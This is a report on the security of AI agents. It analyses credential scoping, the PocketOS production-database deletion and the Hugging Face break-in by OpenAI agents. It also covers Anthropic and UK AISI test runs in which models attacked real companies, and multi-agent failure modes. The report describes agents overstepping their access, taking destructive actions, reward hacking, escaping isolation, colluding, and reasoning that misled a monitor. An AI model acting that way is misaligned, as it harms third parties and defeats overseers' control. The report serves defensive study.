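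A review of the tool alone would have found little risk, because the danger came from the agent connected to it. The agencies do not say whether the attacker holds the agent's credentials or only feeds it instructions. Replacing the credentials would stop an attacker who had stolen them, but not one who sends instructions through the tool. Narrower permissions would limit the damage in both cases.

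Shared credentials make it hard to establish who did what. If a clerk lends an agent her password, the bank's records show the agent's payments as hers. When five agents share a key, it is hard to tell which one acted, and revoking the key stops all five. Anyone who steals an ordinary API key or token can also use it, because it works for whoever holds it.

The identity of the original requester can disappear in a chain of delegation. The clerk might ask a planning agent, which passes the job to a payment agent, which calls the bank. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that existing systems pass on only one identity from such a chain, either the clerk's or the last caller's. The bank therefore cannot tell whether the planning agent had any payment rights to pass on. Tallam writes that with the usual OAuth method for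 acting on a user's behalf, an agent can obtain scopes that an intermediary in the chain never held.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, an AI coding agent "reportedly" deleted the live production database that the company's customers depended on, on 24 April 2026. The best evidence is two first-hand accounts, one from PocketOS and one from Railway, the company that hosted the database.

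The first account came from the founder, Crane, who published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours after the deletion. He wrote that the agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It looked for a token, found one in an unrelated file and deleted the production volume with a single API call, which took nine seconds. Crane had created the token only to add and remove web domains. He believed that the recent backups had gone too, and restored the service from a three-month-old copy.

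Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirmed that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, whereas its web dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them. Railway later recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware also reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to API deletions as well.

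Crane wrote that nobody could limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or even one environment, but that the token in question had the widest access available because the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. If so, Crane was wrong about environments and resources, but he may still have been right about operations, since Abdelwahab mentions no ordinary token that can only change domains. A staging-only token would have protected the production database, but a token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete it.

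What happened inside Cursor is less certain. The evidence is mainly Crane's account and the agent's "confession", a message listing the safety rules it had broken. The model wrote that message when Crane later asked for an explanation, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

For permissions, the agent's reasons matter less than the fact that nobody had issued it the token. In practice, it could use the access PocketOS had granted it plus every credential it could find. A least-privilege review of only the formal grants would have missed the token the agent used to do the damage.

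### Remedies and their limits

The Five Eyes agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and keys, and listing it in a registry. Services should refuse any agent or key not in the registry. The logs can then show which agent acted, and an administrator can cut off one agent without stopping the rest. Companies broadly support the idea. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a digest of comments sent to NIST, lists Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare among the supporters, though some of these firms sell identity or security products.

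Identifying an agent doesn't settle what it is allowed to do. The PocketOS agent could have had its own identity and still used the token it found. A consumer service such as a shop may also be unable to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password. Fisher and Galluzzo report that the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is exploring agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but that the work is at an early stage.

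Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen or forgotten key works. The Five Eyes agencies recommend issuing credentials just in time for high-impact actions and letting them expire when the job ends. A related standard, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties a token to a cryptographic key, so that a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. If Crane's domain token had expired after its first use, it would not have worked when the agent found it. But expiry does not prevent harm while a credential is valid, and any practical lifetime would be longer than the nine seconds the agent needed.

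Checking permission again at each call prevents the reuse of old approvals. The agencies recommend a central policy decision point, a service that allows or denies every request. Most such services check one request at a time, so they can miss harmful combinations. The invoice agent may be allowed to read a confidential contract and to email a supplier, yet doing one after the other can leak the contract. The service needs a record of the session to catch this, but Tallam notes that the common policy engines keep none by design. Asking a person to approve every call is a poor substitute, because people start to click "allow" by reflex.

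The check also has to be outside the model. Crane says both Cursor's rules and his own project's rules warned against destructive actions, but those rules were only text in the model's context. An external check also fails if the agent can go around it, and Railway's older API route had no deletion delay. The safest place for the check is the service that holds the data or money, because every request has to end there. Delayed deletion helps even when the check wrongly allows a call, though it can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

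### The five-plane architecture

Tallam, who works at the AI company Kamiwaza, combined these remedies in a design published in June 2026. A policy program called the reasoning plane, which is separate from the model, decides whether and how each proposed action may go ahead. Four other planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) carry out the decision using tools companies already have, such as firewalls, login systems, device checks and data-access controls. If a plane must do its part before the action and fails, the action does not proceed.

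The design keeps the whole delegation chain. Each link records who held which permissions, when the delegation happened and how long it lasts, and the delegating party signs it. A permission consists of a resource, an operation, a set of conditions and an expiry time, so it can be as narrow as "pay registered suppliers up to $5,000 until noon". The permissions available at the end of the chain are those present in every link:

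K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Here K₀ is the clerk's set and Kₙ is the set of the agent about to act. An attacker who takes over the payment agent can do no more than K* allows.

The intersection matters because grants expire. Without expiry it would be redundant, since delegation can never add permissions and each set is therefore contained in the one before it. Suppose that at 10:00 the clerk delegates payment rights for an hour, and at 10:30 the planning agent passes them on to the payment agent for an hour. Tallam's rule permits this, since it only requires that the second duration be no longer than the first. But the clerk's grant ends at 11:00, and K* then no longer contains the permission, even though the payment agent's grant runs until 11:30.

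The formula has no separate term for the task, so if the clerk delegates all her rights, the agents can keep all of them unless a policy narrows the set. The reasoning plane can narrow it at several points during the work, and can also pause, modify, defer or roll back an action, or refer it to a person. Because it keeps a history of the session, it can block an email that would be harmless if the agent had not just read a confidential contract. As with CaMeL, someone has to write the rules.

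Tallam claims that the design prevents the confused deputy problem. That is true of the update agent, because the design would have blocked a deletion that the insider had no right to make. But it wouldn't stop a hostile invoice for a payment that the clerk is allowed to make, unless another policy caught it.

Tallam evaluated only an implementation of the policy engine's core. Tallam reports that it restricted permissions correctly and produced reconstructable evidence in every trial, that tampering with the records was detectable as intended, and that each decision took less than ten microseconds. These results show that the code meets its specification. Tallam has not tested the full system with a live agent under attack, and supports its safety properties with arguments rather than formal proofs. The speed figure excludes the other planes, where identity checks take tens of milliseconds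 and detailed data classification can take seconds. Adoption may also be hard. Tallam considers the moment when an agent forms its plan the most powerful point to intervene, but concedes that most current agent software gives outside programs the least access then.

### US work on agent identity

US guidance on agent identity is still at the consultation stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST released the draft on 5 February and accepted comments until 2 April (NIST, 2026). It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference session.

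By mid-November the centre had published a summary of the comments and was taking further feedback on a rolling basis. It had not yet issued a draft project description, and NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still did not specify whether the project would produce a working demonstration or something else. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, a term US federal documents have used for AI in general since a 2026 executive order.) *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, describes a separate consultation on agent security run by CAISI, which is part of NIST.

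Deployers can use narrower credentials without waiting for the project. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE, a standard for identifying software services, already support tightly scoped tokens and credentials. But the Technology Policy Institute found a consensus among commenters that NIST's digital identity guidelines, though the right foundation, are incomplete for agents. Standards for delegation chains, for example, are still developing. A proposed specification, Transaction Tokens, would carry the original authorisation through a chain of people and agents, helping to ensure that permissions shrink along the way.

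## Harmful actions that nobody instructed

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing a routine job for the company. Nobody attacked the company, and there is no sign that a hostile document misled the agent. A filter that looks for injected instructions can't prevent this kind of failure, because it involves no injected instructions.

### How an ordinary task leads to harm

People rarely list everything an agent must leave alone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. Security updates require restarts, which reduce uptime, so the agent might disable the updates. It would do well on the stated objective while leaving the system easier to attack. This is specification gaming, which means achieving an objective in a way that defeats its purpose. The problem can be worse with a more capable agent,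 because it finds more ways to reach the objective, including ways nobody thought to forbid.

Training can teach agents to cheat. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, an automated scorer grades the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scorer misses a cheat, the cheat scores as well as honest work. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. It found a way to access the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward.

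Agents have the strongest incentive to cheat when they can't complete a task honestly. On 8 May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task. The task depended on files on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access. A person would probably have asked for the files. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried and failed to break into an internal service to get online. An agent trained only on scores has little reason to stop, because an abandoned task usually scores nothing.

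An agent can take a harmful shortcut only if some system allows it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) recounts a case that ABC News reported on 10 August. A person in Australia used an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate cited the case as an example of the risk of specification gaming. The harm was small, but it fell on someone who had nothing to do with the agent. Tighter permissions on the user's side might not have prevented it if the gym's software failed to check what a customer could change.

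### The US definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. Their central concept is the "SI control incident", which the National Law Review describes as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

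In a control incident, the AI system causes the harm, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. The agencies' examples go beyond hacking to include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and the movement of physical machinery.

The word "implicit" lets the definition cover the uptime agent, whose operator never wrote down that the updates should stay on. The gym case fits less well, because the booking rules belonged to the gym rather than to whoever operated the assistant, and one lost place on a waiting list may not be "significant".

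An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection or by a model intentionally backdoored to misbehave. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. If the invoice agent pays a fraudster because of a line hidden in an invoice, the company needs a better barrier against hostile text. But the problem is in the agent's training or the limits placed on it if it skips the purchase-order check because the order is missing and the payment is due.

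An investigator has to know the cause before applying the definition, but the bank's records look the same in both cases. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, faced this problem when it disclosed an attack by an autonomous agent on 16 July 2026. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that the company did not know which model powered the agent. A criminal could have been directing it. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models were behind the attack and had been trying to solve a test. Hugging Face could not have classified the attack as a control incident before then.

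An expert at BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security, makes this objection in an article summarised by Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. Investigators often don't know the agent's intent when an incident happens, but they have an identity, a set of permissions and a record of actions. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, also treats the exclusion as a blind spot. Both writers have products to sell, but the objection is sound. The definition is useful for labelling an incident after an investigation, but it would do harm if an organisation used it to decide whether to investigate.

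Causes can also be mixed. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, then ran it after another agent posted "GO". If the second agent counts as an adversarial source, the first agent's action was instructed, even though no person had instructed either agent. The phrase "one or more" agents suggests judging the group as a whole, which gives the more sensible answer that the action was uninstructed.

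### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

Agents got online and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some. The agents also used credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online, and took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

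The agents' motive is partly in dispute. OpenAI describes them as searching for answers to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the control of AI systems. Many agents had already worked out their flags by cheating, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

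Transcripts published in August show that at least some of the agents knew they were doing something wrong. Fortune (2026) had suggested in late July that they might not have considered the work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In the transcripts, one agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal, while others refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found that agents generally realised the activity was out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway. The three investigators spent only six days in total at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, but they took no payment and had access to more than a thousand transcripts.

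OpenAI blamed four patterns in the models' behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. It also blamed itself for not applying its production safeguards to the test. The evidence for persistence on seemingly impossible tasks is strong. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack.

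### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Press accounts have since referred to six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six runs. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs.

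All seven were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a flag. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

| Model | Runs | What happened | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, took credentials and user data, and deleted records | That company |
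| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and used stolen credentials | 15 systems that ran the package, including a security company's scanner |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, then stopped on realising it was real | That company |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Those third parties |

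In July Anthropic considered the three incidents then known "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September it had changed its mind and also blamed the models for biased reasoning (interpreting evidence to justify what they were already doing) and recklessness (continuing a task even when this could cause harm). Anthropic has not yet analysed the fourth incident in the same depth, and METR has agreed to investigate all four independently.

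### The British tests and the Medicare portal

The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar incident while testing models from both companies in late July. It ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times and found that in 10 of the runs, the models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

Unlike Anthropic, the institute had allowed internet access on purpose. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that the conditions were deliberately permissive, with misuse filters off, and identifies an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project as the most serious action. The attempts failed and the institute knows of no real-world harm, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*. But the institute had not expected behaviour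 this severe and saw signs of possible deception, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the pattern "genie behavior". Anthropic's September assessment did not cover these runs, but the company plans to examine the transcripts.

Much less is public about the breach involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. TechRadar's article lists the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the scheme's payments, among the outside systems that agents reached. The agents were apparently OpenAI's, since the article reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. It does not describe the agents' task, what they saw or changed, whether patients were affected, or what OpenAI blamed for the breach, so it does not establish how serious the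 breach was.

The same article mentions that Google's Gemini breached three companies in May and that an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The tip shows that an agent can harm outsiders without breaking into anything.

### Incident rates and what they count

Anthropic's first search gives a rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The British tests give 10 runs in 122, or about 8%, nearly 2,000 times higher. Neither rate applies to AI agents in general. Anthropic counted every evaluation run in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not the run offered any reason to attack an outsider. The institute counted repeated attempts at a hard exercise with internet access deliberately left open. Its total also combines seven models, one of which took nearly all the unsanctioned actions.

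Anthropic's second search shows how much the apparent rate of bad runs depends on which transcripts are counted. The search covered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. Although Anthropic had found one more bad run, the apparent rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000, to seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million.

The Hugging Face case gives no usable rate either. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 found one another and about 700 joined the attack. The agents influenced one another, so the attack was closer to one large event than to 700 independent failures.

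A rate for ordinary deployment would have to combine at least three quantities:

observed rate = c × h × d

Here c is the share of tasks in which an agent meets a situation that could prompt it to cause harm, h is the chance that it then acts harmfully, and d is the chance that somebody notices. Tests mostly measure h. With h at 30%, agents would cause harm in 3 out of 100 tasks if c were 10%, but in only 3 out of 100,000 if c were 0.01%. Anthropic acknowledges that it does not know how often such situations arise in deployment.

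Estimates of h also depend on the test. Anthropic simulated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, using a task that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raises these figures. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

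Safeguards also make a large difference. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal harness and standing instructions can reduce its models' propensity to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. OpenAI measured this itself, on one test, so a company's own agent with a different harness may not see the same reduction. Protection can also vary with the model. Anthropic calculated that auto mode, its filter on dangerous tool calls, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident but only 7% of the internal research model's actions in the incident involving that model.

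The known cases are a minimum, because some incidents go unnoticed. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by its July report had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. One of its monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack, since it flagged only about 1% of the actions. The figure rose to about 50% when Anthropic hid the model's written reasoning from the monitor. That reasoning repeatedly claimed that everything was simulated, which had misled the monitor as well.

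Counts from outside the laboratories do not show how often agents act harmfully either. The TechRadar article reports roughly 30 cases disclosed by four developers between July and October, and more than 80 in its author's own tally, but it doesn't give the number of runs needed to calculate a rate. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident. That figure counts companies, so a firm with one incident in a million tasks counts the same as a firm with one every day.

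### Faulty set-ups or misaligned models

One view is that the set-up was to blame and the models were mistaken about where they were. Anthropic told its models that they were offline and asked them to attack something, and they attacked what they could reach. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked. The models used basic techniques, kept to the assigned task and never tried to hide the evidence.

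Mythos 5's false belief about the systems does not seem to fully explain its behaviour. Anthropic tested this by restarting the model from points in the original transcript with edited evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model working on the task also explained away evidence it already had. Fresh copies of the model, shown individual results from the incident without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

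The other two models that Anthropic examined closely responded differently. Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise, and it attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The set-up therefore explains more of its behaviour than of Mythos 5's. The internal research model stopped by itself, which Anthropic treated as an encouraging sign in its July report, but it continued the attack in most of the later reruns.

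A faulty set-up explains less of the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's agents had to get past their isolation and many recognised that they were out of bounds. OpenAI gave them impossible tasks, but those tasks did not require them to attack another company.

"Misaligned" has a narrow meaning here. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents, so its models chose unacceptable ways to do what someone had asked. The agents in the Hugging Face evidence strayed somewhat further from their assignments. Some stopped working on their own tasks and sought access and credentials for the group, and some risked failing their own tests to help, but the group was still mostly trying to beat the scorer.

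Training is a plausible source of this behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to hack rewards, then ran it and eight ordinary Claude models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The altered model attacked in 38% of runs, and the others never did. This is good evidence that reward hacking can spread into more serious misconduct, but it does not prove that reward hacking caused the real incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and the milder forms it saw during training did not become more common over time.

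Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Its own tests give some reason to doubt this. In simulated software and data-engineering tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape its restricted environment in 70% of runs. Newer models did better, with Mythos 5 trying in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. But agents in ordinary workplaces also get wrong or incomplete information, such as a test database connected to the live one or a supplier record that nobody has updated. A deployer can correct the errors it knows about. For the rest, it relies on the agent to stop and ask when the evidence is unclear, which Mythos 5 did not do.

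## Failures that spread between agents

A system of agents can fail even when each agent passes its own tests. Suppose a company replaces the invoice agent with a team. A reader extracts the amounts from invoices, a checker compares them with purchase orders, a planner decides what to pay, and a payment agent calls the bank. Testing the four separately doesn't show what happens when one agent's mistake becomes another's input. Lazer and colleagues similarly say that safety frameworks built around models do not adequately capture collusion or cascading failures.

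### How small errors add up

If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability

pⁿ

This gives the earlier figure of about 37% for 100 steps at 99% reliability. At 99.9%, the chance rises to about 90%. Ordinary testing can easily miss this difference, because an agent that is 99% reliable also has about a 37% chance of passing 100 test runs in a row. A clean record over 100 runs therefore doesn't show that an agent is reliable enough for a long chain.

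The formula assumes that errors are independent, so a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at another. Agents built on the same model violate this assumption. In a chain, this can raise the success rate, because errors that occur together affect fewer tasks. If all 100 steps failed together in 1% of tasks and never failed otherwise, 99% of tasks would succeed.

When one agent checks another's work, it can miss errors that both tend to make. Suppose one agent misreads 1% of amounts and the checking agent misses a tenth of those errors, so 0.1% of amounts go through wrong. If both agents run on the same model and misread smudged digits in the same way, the figure could be close to 1%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls using the same model across agents a model monoculture and lists it among the factors that make cascades more likely.

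A working check can recover a lot. With an error rate of e at each step, and a check that catches and repairs a share d of the errors, the chance of success becomes

(1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ

A check that catches 90% of errors raises the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9%, and the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 90%.

### False output accepted as fact

When a smudge makes the reading agent mistake $1,250 for $12,500, it tells the planning agent that the supplier is owed $12,500, without mentioning the smudge. The planning agent treats the amount as a fact, and if it saves the figure in shared memory, next month's agents will find it.

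*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a false claim spreads between agents and is reinforced by repetition. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of one falsehood through a network of agents. In each round, every upstream agent that holds the falsehood has one independent chance of passing it on. If that chance is 20% and three upstream agents hold it, the next agent adopts it with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. All three may have copied the same misreading of an invoice, but the receiving agent can easily mistake them for three separate confirmations.

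According to *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), honest agents may remember a planted claim and keep republishing it after whoever planted it has withdrawn. A false note in a single agent's memory may likewise remain a problem after its source is removed.

Later agents are also poor at repairing early mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study by Barrak of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. Adding a critic at the end therefore doesn't guarantee a catch rate near the 90% in the calculation above.

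### Trust between agents

Messages between agents also give an attacker a way to move through a system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners note that if agent A fully trusts agent B, a compromise of B can affect A. A deployer may take great care over how the payment agent handles suppliers' emails, yet let it accept anything the planner sends. An attacker who hijacks the reader agent through an invoice can then try to reach the payment agent through the planner.

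The agencies warn that one compromised agent can also exploit consensus mechanisms, rules that let an action proceed when enough agents agree. If the agents communicate over an insecure channel, an attacker can interfere without compromising any of them, by altering messages in transit, replaying old ones, or forging new ones in a trusted agent's name.

### Loops that exhaust resources

Suppose the planner asks the checker to "sort out" an invoice that has no purchase order. The checker returns a vague answer, so the planner splits the job into two subtasks, and the answers to both are just as vague. If every unresolved subtask produces two more, the tenth round has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, subtasks. Each agent has responded reasonably to the message it received, but the company pays for all the model calls, and genuine invoices wait in the queue.

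An attacker can cause the same thing on purpose with a sponge attack, sending inputs designed to use as much computing time, memory or paid access to outside services as possible.

### Joint behaviour nobody configured

Imagine a company that lets each of its two purchasing agents place orders of up to $5,000 without approval. A manager asks for $8,000 of laptops. The first agent can't place the order, so it buys half and passes the rest to the second agent, which buys it. Both orders are within the limit, and both agents would pass a test of whether they respect it, but nobody has approved an $8,000 purchase.

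The failure occurs because the rule applies to each order, while the company cares about the total. It involves no hostile text or false statement. Agents can also work together on a much larger scale, as about 700 did in the attack on Hugging Face.

### The Five Eyes scenario

The Five Eyes agencies combine several of these mechanisms in a hypothetical scenario. An organisation runs closely interdependent planning, retrieval and execution agents, which delegate tasks and choose tools on their own without strong validation or guardrails.

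The failure begins with a small flaw in orchestration, the software that coordinates the agents. The agents repeatedly replan and hand one another ambiguous subtasks, and the growing number of tool calls and messages strains the system's resources until parts of it fail. Agents then hallucinate, producing plausible statements with no basis in fact, and agents downstream accept these statements as true.

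In this degraded state, one agent selects a malicious or misconfigured third-party tool. The tool sends harmful instructions back into the system and compromises another agent. Because the agents trust one another, the compromise spreads false information and exposes sensitive documents in the organisation's retrieval store, and the system ends up overloaded.

The agencies conclude that the failure comes from the system's interconnected structure and autonomous behaviour rather than from a single bug. This fairly describes how the damage spreads, but at several points in the scenario one ordinary control would have limited it. A cap on replanning would have stopped the overload, and an approved list of tools would probably have kept the malicious one out. The agencies do not estimate how likely such a sequence is, and each additional step it needs makes the full sequence less likely.

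### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. The examples here are invented:

| Failure | Agents' objectives | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | They fail to cooperate | Two payment agents each pay the same invoice |
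| Conflict | Different but overlapping | They fail to cooperate, though some could gain at no cost to the rest | A buyer's agent and a supplier's agent haggle until the delivery date has passed |
| Collusion | Often competing, sometimes shared | They cooperate when they should not | Two suppliers' agents keep their prices high |

Researchers demonstrated miscoordination by training two copies of GPT-3.5 on different driving conventions. One learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. Both had learned a valid rule, so testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong. The researchers created the clash deliberately, so the 77.5% failure rate is not an estimate of how often deployed agents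 will hold incompatible conventions.

As an example of conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark in which language models share a resource such as a fishing lake. Even with the most advanced of the 15 models tested, the resource survived only 54% of the time. Making each agent more faithful to its own user wouldn't necessarily help, because the users' interests may diverge.

Hammond and colleagues take their main example of collusion from German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in areas with two competing stations, and by 9% across markets with any competition. They think this strongly suggests that the programs learned to collude. The programs were not language-model agents, but the case shows why proof of intent is a poor test for regulators, since prices can rise without anyone telling the software to cooperate.

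Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as models get better at communicating and reasoning about others, but greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse. The laptop order counts as collusion under their broad definition, which includes unwanted cooperation between agents that share a goal. The misread invoice fits none of the three categories. Hammond and colleagues treat failures that come from incompetence or vulnerability separately, under risk factors such as network effects and security.

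### Teams compared with single agents

The most useful experiment on whether teams contain errors or multiply them is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, software repair and office work. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, giving each the same prompts, tools and overall computing budget. The averages were:

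| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Agents working separately, outputs joined at the end | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Agents debating as equals | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Orchestrator directing and checking the others | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Orchestrator plus messages between the others | 45.2% | 44.3 |

Only the agents that worked separately did clearly worse than a single agent. The design partly explains this, because the program that combined their outputs did not compare them or take a vote.

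The averages combine tasks with very different results. On financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel, an orchestrated team solved 63% of tasks, compared with 35% for a single agent. On a planning game based on Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, the single agent solved 57% and the orchestrated team 28%. A single agent crafted a wall in three steps, while the team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see.

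In teams where an orchestrator or peers reviewed the work, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average. These teams did not solve more tasks overall, probably because the agents used so much of their fixed budget on coordinating. Teams also made a new kind of mistake, coordination failures such as misreading one another's messages. The rate of these failures was 1.8% with a simple orchestrator and 12.4% in the most complicated arrangement.

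People also often quote this experiment's figures for error amplification, which are 17.2 times for separate agents and 4.4 times for orchestrated ones. These figures measure the extra computational work caused by coordination failures, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' records. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses both in discussing a theorem about the probability of failure, but they cannot be ratios of failure rates. Single agents already failed on 53% of tasks, so no team could fail even twice as often. From the averages above, the separate agents failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and the orchestrated teams about equally often.

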